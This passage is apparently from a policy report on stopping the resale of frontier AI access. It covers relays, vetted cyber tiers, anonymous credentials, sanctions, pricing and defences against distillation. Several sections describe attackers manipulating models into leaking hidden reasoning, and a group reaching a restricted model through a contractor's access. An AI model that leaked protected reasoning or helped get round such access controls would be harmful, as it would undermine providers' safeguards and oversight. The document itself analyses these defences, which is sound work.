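Even so, binding would change what people can sell. At present, a supplier can sell a copied key and have nothing more to do with the buyer. If the key were locked in a chip, the supplier would have to hand over the device or keep a computer running to sign or forward requests, and investigators might find that computer. Binding would also have helped against the thefts behind Microsoft's lawsuit over stolen Azure keys, because the copied keys would not have worked on their own. The extra work would fall mainly on honest customers with complicated systems. A firm that runs the same program on 200 servers would need to manage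 a private key on each or set up a central signing service.

OpenAI now requires individual members of its cybersecurity programme to have a hardware security key, a small physical device that proves its presence when they log in. A passkey stored on a phone or in a password manager doesn't meet this requirement. The secret inside the security key can't leave it, and OpenAI checks the manufacturer's signed information about the device's model.

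Requiring users to sign in with a key should stop them from sharing an account by emailing each other a password. But the key proves only that its owner signed in, and the owner can then leave a computer running that forwards other people's requests.

Axios reports that ChatGPT users can buy two keys for $68. The risk of losing the account is a bigger drawback than the price. Someone who has lost their keys but saved a recovery code must wait 48 hours, and someone who has lost everything may never get back in. OpenAI first set September 1, 2026, as the deadline for members to comply, but its help pages now give October 1.

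### Vetting customers for dangerous capabilities

Ordinary safeguards also block some legitimate work, such as testing a company's defences by attacking them. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme, now called Daybreak, relaxes these safeguards for vetted customers. Individuals and organisations can apply for the lower level, Daybreak Blue. Only organisations can apply for the higher level, Daybreak Red, and they need further approval to use OpenAI's newest security model, GPT-6 Cyber.

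To show what each level adds, OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often the models completed requests for advanced techniques, such as bypassing a login or combining several flaws into one attack.

| Access | Model tested | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.5% |
| Daybreak Blue | GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.0% |
| Daybreak Red | GPT-5.6-Cyber | 95.0% |

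Blue removes filters that hinder everyday defensive work, but it hardly changed the result on this test. Someone who rented a Blue account would therefore get little extra help with advanced attacks, while a Red account would be very valuable to an attacker.

OpenAI forbids Daybreak customers from reselling access, forwarding outsiders' requests or building the access into a product for others. Organisations that also serve the public through OpenAI's API must keep Daybreak in a separate project for internal work. API requests to GPT-6 Cyber must come from approved network addresses, so a stolen key won't work from an attacker's own computer. The address check would not stop an employee from forwarding a friend's requests from inside the company.

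That employee is more dangerous with a Red account than with an ordinary one. A relay that forwards requests to the standard model leaves that model's safeguards in place, but anyone who gets in through a Red account also gets the relaxed safeguards. The request may not look suspicious, because approved customers are allowed to test other people's systems with the owner's permission, and OpenAI can't tell from a prompt whether the owner agreed. Vetting therefore relies more on knowing the user where the content of a request is least informative. OpenAI says in *Request Daybreak Access* that its measures are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

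Vetting's main advantage is that an approved account is hard to replace. An organisation that loses Red has to persuade OpenAI to approve it again, and a contract or purchase doesn't guarantee approval. A provider with a few hundred vetted customers can also have people investigate each alarm.

OpenAI used a much shorter list for GPT-5.6, limiting access from June 26 to July 9, 2026 to about twenty organisations whose names it had shared with the US government. The Substack newsletter okhodjaev reports that two White House offices had asked for a staggered release, and that an internal OpenAI memo described the government as approving access customer by customer. The White House later denied that it had approved anything. A list of twenty is easy to supervise, although each organisation may have thousands of employees. Thirteen days is too short to test how well the list keeps others out.

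Unauthorised users have gained access to at least one restricted model. Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April 2026, and a private group was soon using it. According to Bloomberg's reporting, summarised by Fortune (2026), one member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group used that person's access and guessed the model's location with the help of information hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training startup. The Next Web reports that the group communicated through a private Discord channel and gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. The group had reportedly been using the model regularly, though not for cyberattacks, and still had access when Bloomberg published the story on April 21.

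Anthropic said that it was investigating "a report" of access through a vendor's systems, which suggests that it may have learned of the leak from journalists. It had no evidence that the access went further. Because the reported access came through a vendor, vetting customers carefully would not have prevented it. A provider has to apply the same limits to contractors and its own staff, and it can't rely on a model's location being hard to guess.

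A vetted list also doesn't restrict access to models it doesn't cover. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, cites Anthropic's account of a Chinese state-sponsored group that automated most of an operation against about thirty targets in late 2025. The group used a commercially available model with its own software around it.

OpenAI has a similar access programme for beneficial life-science work that needs a less restricted model. Vetting may work better in biology than in cybersecurity, because many good security researchers work alone, while most people with a legitimate need for help with dangerous pathogens work in laboratories that have safety committees and can confirm who they are. The risk of a rogue employee is the same in both fields, but the harm could be much greater in biology.

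### Proving one fact without a name

A provider can enforce most of its rules without knowing customers' names. To limit each person to one account, it only has to know that a new customer hasn't signed up before. Anonymous credentials, which cryptographers have worked on since the 1980s, let a customer prove this while revealing little else.

An issuer that the provider trusts, such as a government office or a bank, checks the person's documents. The issuer then signs a digital credential, stored on the person's phone, that contains a secret number *s* and facts such as the country of residence. When the person signs up with a provider, the phone sends a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that shows a statement is true without revealing anything more. The statement might be that the person holds a credential from this issuer and that the country in it is on the provider's list of permitted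 countries. The provider doesn't learn the person's name or which country it is. In a well-designed system, the provider and the issuer can't identify the person even by comparing their records.

To prevent second accounts, the phone also calculates a tag:

tag = *F*(*s*, provider's name)

The function *F* hides the secret *s*, and the proof shows that the phone used the *s* from the signed credential. The same person always has the same tag at Anthropic, so Anthropic would notice a second account. OpenAI would see a different tag for that person, so the two companies couldn't match their customers by comparing tags.

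A provider could ban a tag permanently, and that ban would be much harder to escape than one on a phone number or email address. But a permanent tag also lets the provider connect everything that person does on its service. If the calculation included the month, each person would get a new tag every month, which would give them more privacy but would also let banned people return under a new tag.

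Renting defeats these credentials much as it defeats a passport check. A person in Lisbon can make a valid proof, open an account and give it to a relay. A secure chip may prevent anyone from copying the secret number, but it can't prevent its owner from approving a sign-up for money. The limit on accounts would still work, because each willing person could open only one account per provider and couldn't open another there after a permanent ban. But the limit depends on the issuers, since someone with credentials from three issuers, each with a different secret, would have three tags and could open three accounts with the same provider.

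Anonymous credentials also remove useful evidence. A provider that checks ordinary IDs might notice that 300 new customers all had documents from one small town, and could warn the people in the photographs. With anonymous credentials, it would see only 300 valid proofs. Some cryptographers have suggested discouraging people from renting out their credentials by linking each one to something its owner wouldn't want to share, such as access to a bank account. This would probably deter people with savings more than the poor people whom relays recruit, and recruits who rented out their credentials anyway would have more to lose.

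The country in a credential is where the issuer thinks the person lives, which may not be where the person is today. A credential could also include nationality, which could help with an order like the Fable 5 directive, but it would not show who was using the account afterwards.

### Surveillance, breaches and exclusion

People ask chatbots about their illnesses, debts and legal problems, and an identity check can connect those questions to a legal name. TechRadar reports that Anthropic's check made some Claude users worry about what would happen to their data. Anthropic responds to such concerns partly by separating the records. A company called Persona holds the ID images and selfies, and Anthropic can look at them when necessary, for example during an appeal, but doesn't keep copies or train its models on them. This limits what a thief could take from Anthropic, but it is less helpful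 against a government, which could legally demand the ID from Persona and the conversations from Anthropic.

Each company that handles customer data is another target for hackers. Axios reports that a breach linked to Mixpanel, an analytics firm, exposed the names, email addresses and device information of OpenAI customers in 2025. Separately, hackers used a compromised third-party AI account to reach internal systems at Vercel, whose gateway handles other developers' requests. A provider could reduce the risk by deleting ID images soon after the check. But to enforce a limit of one account per person, it would have to keep something to recognise the person by later, such as a hash of the document number.

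Some people can't pass an identity check. The World Bank has estimated that roughly 850 million people, many of them children, have no official proof of identity. Anthropic refuses temporary paper documents and digital IDs, which may be all that a refugee or someone with a lost passport has. The harm is smaller if only the most dangerous capabilities require the check. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, members of OpenAI's programme who don't meet the new security requirement can still use ChatGPT with standard access.

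Vetting can also exclude whole countries. Daybreak isn't available everywhere, so a hospital's security team in an unsupported country may have to face well-equipped attackers without it. RUSI warns that gatekeeping by American companies and the US government will encourage other countries to build their own models or adopt open-weight ones. It notes that Singapore's national AI programme already builds on Alibaba's Qwen. If a country runs an open model on its own computers, no American provider can monitor its use or ban anyone. This is a reason to limit what requires vetting, but it doesn't justify opening an attack-capable model to everyone.

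RUSI accepts that there are reasonable arguments for different levels of access. Its main complaint is about accountability: who sets the levels, on what published criteria, and what someone can do after a refusal. OpenAI's support staff can't overturn a failed verification or explain the checks behind it. The company also removed some people's Blue access because of a technical error in its verification process. It apologised and invited them to reapply, but did not guarantee they would regain access.

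Providers have good reason to keep the details of their fraud checks private, because those details would help relays pass the checks. A provider can still publish who is eligible, tell people the general reason for a refusal, and let someone outside the verification team decide appeals.

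## Designs that act on intermediaries and their profits

A provider can investigate each of a few hundred vetted customers, but not everyone who uses Claude through a coding tool, a cloud platform or an aggregator. Other proposals leave checks on end users to the intermediary and are meant to change what the intermediary earns or risks. Some would impose stricter obligations on lawful resellers, while others would make relays less profitable, riskier to run, or less useful to their customers.

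### Licensed resale

Under licensed resale, a provider sells in bulk only to intermediaries it has approved. The reseller identifies its customers, records who sent which requests, and accepts audits. A flow-down clause requires it to impose the provider's rules on those customers, including any who also resell. A reseller that fails to meet these requirements loses access, much as a foreign bank can lose its dollar account.

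Existing contracts contain parts of this, such as the country limits in Anthropic's terms for Google's cloud. In 2025, Amazon asked new customers who wanted to use Claude on Bedrock, its service for running other companies' models, to give a company name, a website and an intended use. Those details help with a first check but reveal little about the customer's own customers. OpenRouter, an aggregator, already passes user identifiers to providers that require them.

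Cloud resale also affects who can look for misuse. Amazon has told Bedrock customers in its documentation that model makers can't see their prompts or answers. This protects the data of customers such as hospitals, but it also prevents Anthropic from searching those requests for signs of distillation. A licence for such a platform would therefore have to cover monitoring as well as identification.

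An auditor could check a reseller's records by sampling them. Suppose a reseller has no real identification for 5% of its customers. A random sample of 60 customers has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. But a laboratory may be a single account among thousands, so sampling customers could easily miss it. If that account produces 10% of the traffic, a random sample of 30 requests has about a 96% chance of including at least one from it. Auditors should therefore sample requests and ask the reseller to show who was behind each sampled request.

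The threat of losing access works best on resellers that earn only a small share of their revenue from doubtful customers. A large reseller might earn $1 million a year from doubtful customers and $50 million in total from selling the model. A 5% chance of losing the whole business would cost it $2.5 million on average, so it should drop the doubtful customers. A small aggregator that earns $1 million of its $2 million from doubtful customers would lose only $100,000 on average at the same 5% risk, so it may keep them. A provider could ask small resellers for a deposit that they forfeit if they break the rules. The threat is also less credible against the biggest platforms. Anthropic, for example, depends on Amazon and Google for computing power and investment as well as sales, so it can hardly threaten to cut them off.

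*Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* (2026), from the Washington think tank the Atlantic Council, recommends that governments require AI resellers and business customers to disclose their beneficial owners at every step in the chain. It draws on the spyware trade, in which companies set up subsidiaries where the rules are looser. After Israel's export controls restricted the spyware maker QuaDream, the company reached European customers through a subsidiary outside Israel. The paper also recommends regulating the whole network of subsidiaries, resellers and investors, and tracking the officers and owners of restricted companies, because people from spyware firms often reappear at new ones.

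Disclosure would help a provider most when a cloud company or reseller has not told it who owns a customer. It would do little about a shell company whose registered owner is a hired stranger. The Atlantic Council also suggests expanding the Commerce Department's Affiliates Rule, but that rule has little bearing on remote use of models. Unless Congress or BIS changes this, providers would have to require disclosure through their contracts.

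Requiring paperwork from resellers would help even if only the honest ones complied and relays ignored it. NSA, CISA and FBI report that Chinese laboratories use clouds and aggregators as well as relays, and providers can change their contracts with clouds and aggregators now. A laboratory that lost these lawful routes would have to rely on sellers who may substitute models or keep its data. The chip trade offers a modest precedent for the paperwork. Arnold & Porter (2025), a law firm, advises companies to consider asking for end-user certificates when they sell or resell controlled AI technology, and to identify the end user even when the buyer is American. Smugglers will sign false certificates, but prosecutors can use those lies against them later, and honest sellers can show that they asked who the end user was.

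### Sharing warnings between companies

A relay that loses its accounts at one provider can carry on at another, and a distillation campaign may spread across so many companies that none sees much of it. Companies already share some information. Anthropic used other companies' observations to attribute the February campaigns, and Sun (2026), in *The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach*, mentions a coalition of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google against distillation. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which all three belong, lists common distillation methods in its *Issue Brief* (2026), such as asking a model to grade answers and describe its grading in detail. The list gives companies shared terms, but no accounts, payment details or network addresses to check against their own records.

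The three US agencies want model providers, clouds and aggregators to compare such details. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that the agencies don't say who should organise this or what legal protection participants would have. A group limited to the three leading developers would leave out the clouds and aggregators.

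How companies use each other's warnings matters as much as whether they share them. Suppose three providers each run a detector that catches 90% of relay customers and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones, with independent errors. If every provider bans anyone flagged by any of the three, about 3% of honest customers lose access to all of them. If providers act only when at least two detectors agree, they still catch about 97% of relay customers who use the same details at all three, but wrongly flag only about 0.03% of honest ones. Real errors would overlap more, and a careful relay would use different details at each provider. Even so, a shared warning should lead a provider to check its own evidence, and should not be enough for a ban.

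Antitrust law supports the same conclusion. In 2014 the US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, because the information is usually technical, unlike prices or business plans. A list of servers that run relay software fits that description fairly well. An agreement among the three leading providers to refuse a named customer looks more like a boycott, especially if the customer is training a competing model. Each company should therefore decide for itself whether to refuse a customer, and none should share what particular customers spend.

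Privacy law limits what the warnings can contain. Under European data protection law, fraud prevention can justify sharing personal data, but only as much as that purpose requires. Sharing payment details and network addresses is easier to justify than sharing conversations, which may reveal an illness or a trade secret. Hashing alone may not hide the data. For example, a company that receives a plain hash of a ten-digit phone number can recover the number by trying all ten billion possibilities. The participants would need to add a secret key before hashing, and have a separate body hold the key and compare the results.

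### Sanctions and prosecution

Relays don't sign contracts with flow-down clauses, so several writers want the US government to punish their operators. Dagher, Xiao and Feldman argue that the government already has the tools to go after resellers, who advertise openly on GitHub, Taobao and Telegram. The advertising makes resellers easy to find, but punishing them is much harder.

Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* sets out a three-phase plan aimed mainly at the laboratories. It describes companies' own defences as triage, because a laboratory that loses its accounts faces almost no other consequence.

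1. Commerce would put DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax on the Entity List and normally refuse licences for exports to them. It would need only reasonable cause, based on specific facts, to believe that they threaten US national security or foreign policy.
2. The president would create a sanctions programme for the theft of AI capabilities. The Treasury could then block individual executives and engineers, along with the operators of proxy services that supplied the accounts. It could also stop American clouds from renting the listed laboratories computing power for AI training.
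3. If the laboratories carried on, the Treasury would block them entirely and threaten foreign cloud companies that served them.

Each phase would have conditions for easing the pressure, such as dismantling the fraudulent accounts. Just Security prefers sanctions to prosecution because the United States would struggle to enforce an indictment against someone in China. It considers unauthorised-access charges a better fit than trade-secret charges, since the campaigns used fraudulent credentials and it is unclear whether a model's answers count as trade secrets. In July 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced an investigation into Chinese theft of intellectual property and possible sanctions, according to the Atlantic Council.

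Blocking sanctions on a relay operator in Shenzhen would freeze any property it has within US reach, but it may have none. The sanctions could have more effect through the businesses the operator relies on. The issuers of major stablecoins can freeze tokens in a wallet, and payment companies that need dollars may avoid a sanctioned customer, as many banks avoided Russian trade. But most relays can take payment through Alipay or WeChat in somebody else's name.

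Sanctions could also hurt the providers they are meant to protect, because civil liability under OFAC's rules is strict. Anthropic could owe a penalty if a blocked operator held Claude accounts under borrowed names, even without knowing it. That risk might lead Anthropic to reject a larger number of honest customers from places where relays find recruits.

Operators are also easy to replace, and new ones can set up much faster than the Treasury can list them. The best response is to pursue the suppliers who run the accounts behind many relays. Removing a network like the one with 20,000 accounts in Anthropic's February report should disrupt far more sellers than closing one shopfront. Some suppliers may also be within reach, because the shell companies in the United States have addresses and bank accounts there, and an indicted operator risks arrest when travelling. Whether these measures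 would work depends on how many large suppliers there are, which nobody has established.

Sun objects more broadly that enforcement against the laboratories does not change their reasons for wanting American capabilities. Chinese cities subsidise AI companies and compete to attract them. For example, a development zone in Beijing reimburses 40% of computing costs for companies that use domestic chips and 30% for those that use other chips. On this view, chip controls make companies more dependent on subsidised domestic computing and so more inclined to follow the state's priorities, which include acquiring AI capabilities by every available route, so demand moves to other routes if the United States closes one.

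This argument is stronger against the first phase, which restricts chips, than against penalties for relay operators. The provider also wants some redirection. If a laboratory stops distilling Claude and pays experts to write training data instead, the restriction has worked, even though the laboratory still improves. Sun accepts that prosecutions change how others weigh breaking the law.

Klaassen (2026), in *The AI Model Distillation Paradox*, objects that Washington defends American laboratories' training on the world's writing as fair use but calls Chinese training on American models' outputs malicious. A case against a relay operator for using stolen cards or forged identities would avoid this objection, because fraud is wrong whatever the customer does with the answers. It would also be less likely to provoke retaliation than sanctions on China's leading AI companies. Beijing might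 respond to such sanctions by restricting exports of critical minerals, which the United States can't easily replace, according to Just Security. Beijing has less reason to defend relay operators, since Chinese police have detained at least one.

### Making resale unprofitable

Providers can also attack a relay's income without identifying anyone. For a relay that shares subscriptions, the lowest possible price per dollar of official use is

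break-even price = monthly fee / value of the permitted use at API prices

For a $200 subscription, the result depends on how much use the plan allows. The limits in the table are illustrative, and the calculation leaves out the relay's other costs.

| Monthly use allowed, at API prices | Relay's break-even price per dollar of use |
|---|---|
| $10,000 | 2 cents |
| $2,000 | 10 cents |
| $1,000 | 20 cents |
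| $400 | 50 cents |
| $200 | $1 |

A relay that charges the usual 14 cents for a dollar's worth of Claude needs about $1,430 of use to break even. If the limit fell below that, the relay could raise its price, and many customers would probably still pay 20 or 30 cents. To remove the discount altogether, the provider would have to stop selling flat plans at a discount.

In August 2025, Anthropic added weekly limits to its subscriptions, partly because some customers were sharing accounts and reselling access. It said one customer on a $200 plan had used tens of thousands of dollars' worth of the model, and it expected the limits to affect fewer than 5% of subscribers.

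Those few may include some of the most committed honest customers. A programmer who gets $1,000 of use from a $200 plan would have to pay another $600 at API prices to keep working as much if the limit fell to $400 of use. Many people also choose a flat plan to know what they will pay each month. Some customers would leave for OpenAI if only Anthropic lowered its limits, and the two companies would risk an antitrust case if they agreed to lower them together.

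Higher prices would also do little to stop a laboratory. If each of the 28.8 million exchanges in the Alibaba case used 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, the range Lambert assumed for earlier campaigns, the total was 288 to 720 billion tokens. At an illustrative average of $5 per million tokens, the campaign would have cost $1.4 million to $3.6 million at full price, which Alibaba could easily afford. Closing the gap between flat and metered prices would mainly remove customers who use relays to save money, including those in supported countries.

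Abuse of free credit is easier to fix, because relays earn little from the $5 credit each new customer gets. A provider could release the credit only after a customer has spent $5, or limit it to the cheapest model. The spending requirement would keep students and hobbyists who can't pay from trying the API, but a provider could offer them credit through a university. The requirement also would not stop someone who pays the first $5 with a stolen card.

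*Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* lists resellers of unused quotas among the market's participants. A subscriber who uses a tenth of a plan might sell the rest to a relay and keep using the account normally. Smaller plans would leave such subscribers with less to sell and would also save honest light users money.

Limiting simultaneous use targets pooling more directly. Suppose 50 people share an account, and each uses it 10% of the time, independently of the others. On average, five are active at once. If the account allows only three sessions, demand will exceed the limit about 75% of the time. The relay would need nine sessions, or three accounts, to serve everyone about 98% of the time, so the limit would triple its account costs. Customers in one time zone tend to work the same hours, which would make the peaks higher.

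However, honest programmers increasingly run several coding agents at once, and ten agents working for one person can look like ten people. A limit of three sessions would slow down that programmer as much as it would slow down the relay. The provider could sell extra sessions to programmers who need them, but a relay could buy them too. The limit would still be useful if the extra sessions cost enough to remove the relay's discount.

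### Withholding reasoning and altering answers

A provider can make copied answers less valuable to a distiller, whichever route the request took. For example, providers usually hide most of the intermediate steps that reasoning models write before they answer. On September 30, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* reported that since early July, operators had been manipulating its models into revealing their hidden reasoning, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or entering a database.

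In November, OpenAI described its defences in *Combatting adversarial distillation*. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that, in an internal test, attempts to extract reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra but only 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. If a customer edits an earlier message, the API now discards the hidden reasoning that followed it, so the customer can't change the context and ask the model to explain its previous thoughts. Classifiers also check whether the model is leaking reasoning into the instructions it sends to other software. OpenAI found that models trained on exact reasoning did better at coding and defensive security tasks than models trained on summaries, which explains why distillers want the full text.

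Anthropic reported a similar improvement in October. Its *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) says early evidence suggests that new methods have cut the data distillers harvest by around 90% to 99%. On the Chinese news site DoNews, 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 推出新防护措施，模型蒸馏攻击窃取数据量最高降低 99%*, reports more specifically that distillers now obtain between a tenth and a hundredth as many *reasoning* tokens as before. A laboratory can still train on final answers, and Anthropic can measure the reduction only for attacks it knows about.

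These defences work without knowing who the customer is, so a relay doesn't weaken them much. But they also affect honest customers. O'Shei argues that people pay for reasoning tokens and need to see them, because the reasoning is often the first sign that an agent has stopped following instructions. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) puts the false-positive rate of Anthropic's classifiers below 0.1%, but notes that Anthropic can block a legitimate request and still charge for it. If that rate applies to each request, a programmer who sends 200 a day could be wrongly blocked as often as every five days, and a company that sends 10,000 could be wrongly blocked up to ten times a day. Refunding the charges for these blocked requests would cost Anthropic little.

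The joint advisory goes further and recommends subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. CyberInsider reports that the agencies reserve this for high-confidence cases, in which a provider might reduce the model's reasoning or send requests to a weaker model. According to SecureWorld, the provider might also vary the style of its answers or reach the same correct answer by a different route. The agencies want providers to hide these changes from distillers, who would switch accounts if they learned of them, but to tell safety researchers and independent evaluators about them.

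A secret downgrade can harm an honest customer more than a ban. A banned customer knows something is wrong and can appeal or buy another model, but one who unknowingly gets worse answers may build faulty software or blame its own staff. The provider may not discover its mistake either, because a customer who doesn't know about the downgrade won't complain about it. The provider would also be charging for one model and supplying another, as researchers caught some relays doing.

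Mistakes are likely because legitimate work can look like distillation. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that every method on its list has harmless uses. For example, a company testing its own customer-service chatbot might ask Claude to grade thousands of answers and explain each score, much as DeepSeek did. If the suspect account belongs to a relay, most of the people who get worse answers may be programmers who have never distilled anything. SecureWorld notes that since the advisory made the practice public, other heavy users may reasonably wonder whether their own answers are getting worse.

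Defences against automated copying may already have affected honest businesses that rely on web search data. Montti (2026), in *Google's AI Distillation Reports Add New Context To SERP Poisoning*, connects Google's reports on its work against distillation with disruption to the tools these businesses use to track websites' positions in search results. This connection does not establish that the defences caused the disruption.

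Sending a suspect to a weaker model is the alteration that does the most harm if the suspicion is wrong, and a distiller can detect it by asking questions with known answers. The agencies say that distillers already run such quality checks. Varying the steps leading to a correct answer is much less harmful and harder to detect, though it probably also reduces the answers' training value less. A provider should therefore prefer changes that keep the answer correct. If it does use a weaker model, it should have a person review the evidence first, set an end date, and refund the customer if the suspicion proves wrong. The provider could disclose the general practice in its terms of service without notifying individual suspects.

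### Lawful access to less dangerous models

Relays in China attract customers partly because those customers cannot lawfully buy Claude. A provider could let these customers buy, under their own names, a model with strong safeguards at a competitive price. The United States has tried something similar with chips. According to Just Security, the Trump administration began in January 2026 to review sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to Chinese commercial buyers case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them, while Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips stayed restricted.

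One argument for lawful access is that bans are hard to keep in place. Cody (2026), in *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold*, argues that the June controls on Fable were hard to sustain while comparable capabilities remained available elsewhere. If a programmer in Shanghai can already get similar help from Kimi, banning an equivalent American model protects very little.

Lawful access would also make the remaining relay traffic easier to monitor. In the earlier example, one bad user shared an account with 49 ordinary ones, and the account's flag rate was only 0.89%. If 40 of the ordinary users left for a lawful service, the rate would rise to 2.45%, almost five times the rate of an honest account. The relay could prevent this rise only if it could still find new ordinary customers to replace them.

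Anthropic argues that even ordinary use is part of the danger, and says it offers no commercial access in China for national security reasons. Just Security cites dozens of Chinese military contracts for systems built on DeepSeek's models as evidence that commercial AI reaches the armed forces. A weaker model can also be worth distilling, as Zhipu's switch to an older Claude model showed. Distillation would be harder for an identified, lawful customer with a volume limit than for a relay, but a laboratory could still use several companies as fronts.

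The model would also have to be good enough to attract relay customers. Just Security puts the average gap between Chinese and American models since 2023 at about seven months. An American model older than that would offer little more than Chinese models do, so customers who wanted the best model would stay with the relays. A newer one would draw more of them away, but it would also give Chinese companies some of the advantage that Anthropic wants to withhold. A recent model with strict safeguards could be a good compromise if the aim is to prevent cyberattacks, but if the aim is to preserve a national lead, any model attractive enough to shrink the relay market would partly defeat it.

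Chinese law is a further obstacle. According to Sun, the security assessment required for public AI services runs to more than 100 pages and covers the origins of the training data and 31 kinds of content risk. An American provider would have to reveal a lot to Chinese regulators and make its model follow their censorship rules. Selling only to companies for internal use might avoid these requirements, but it would exclude the students, hobbyists and independent developers who account for much of the relays' business.
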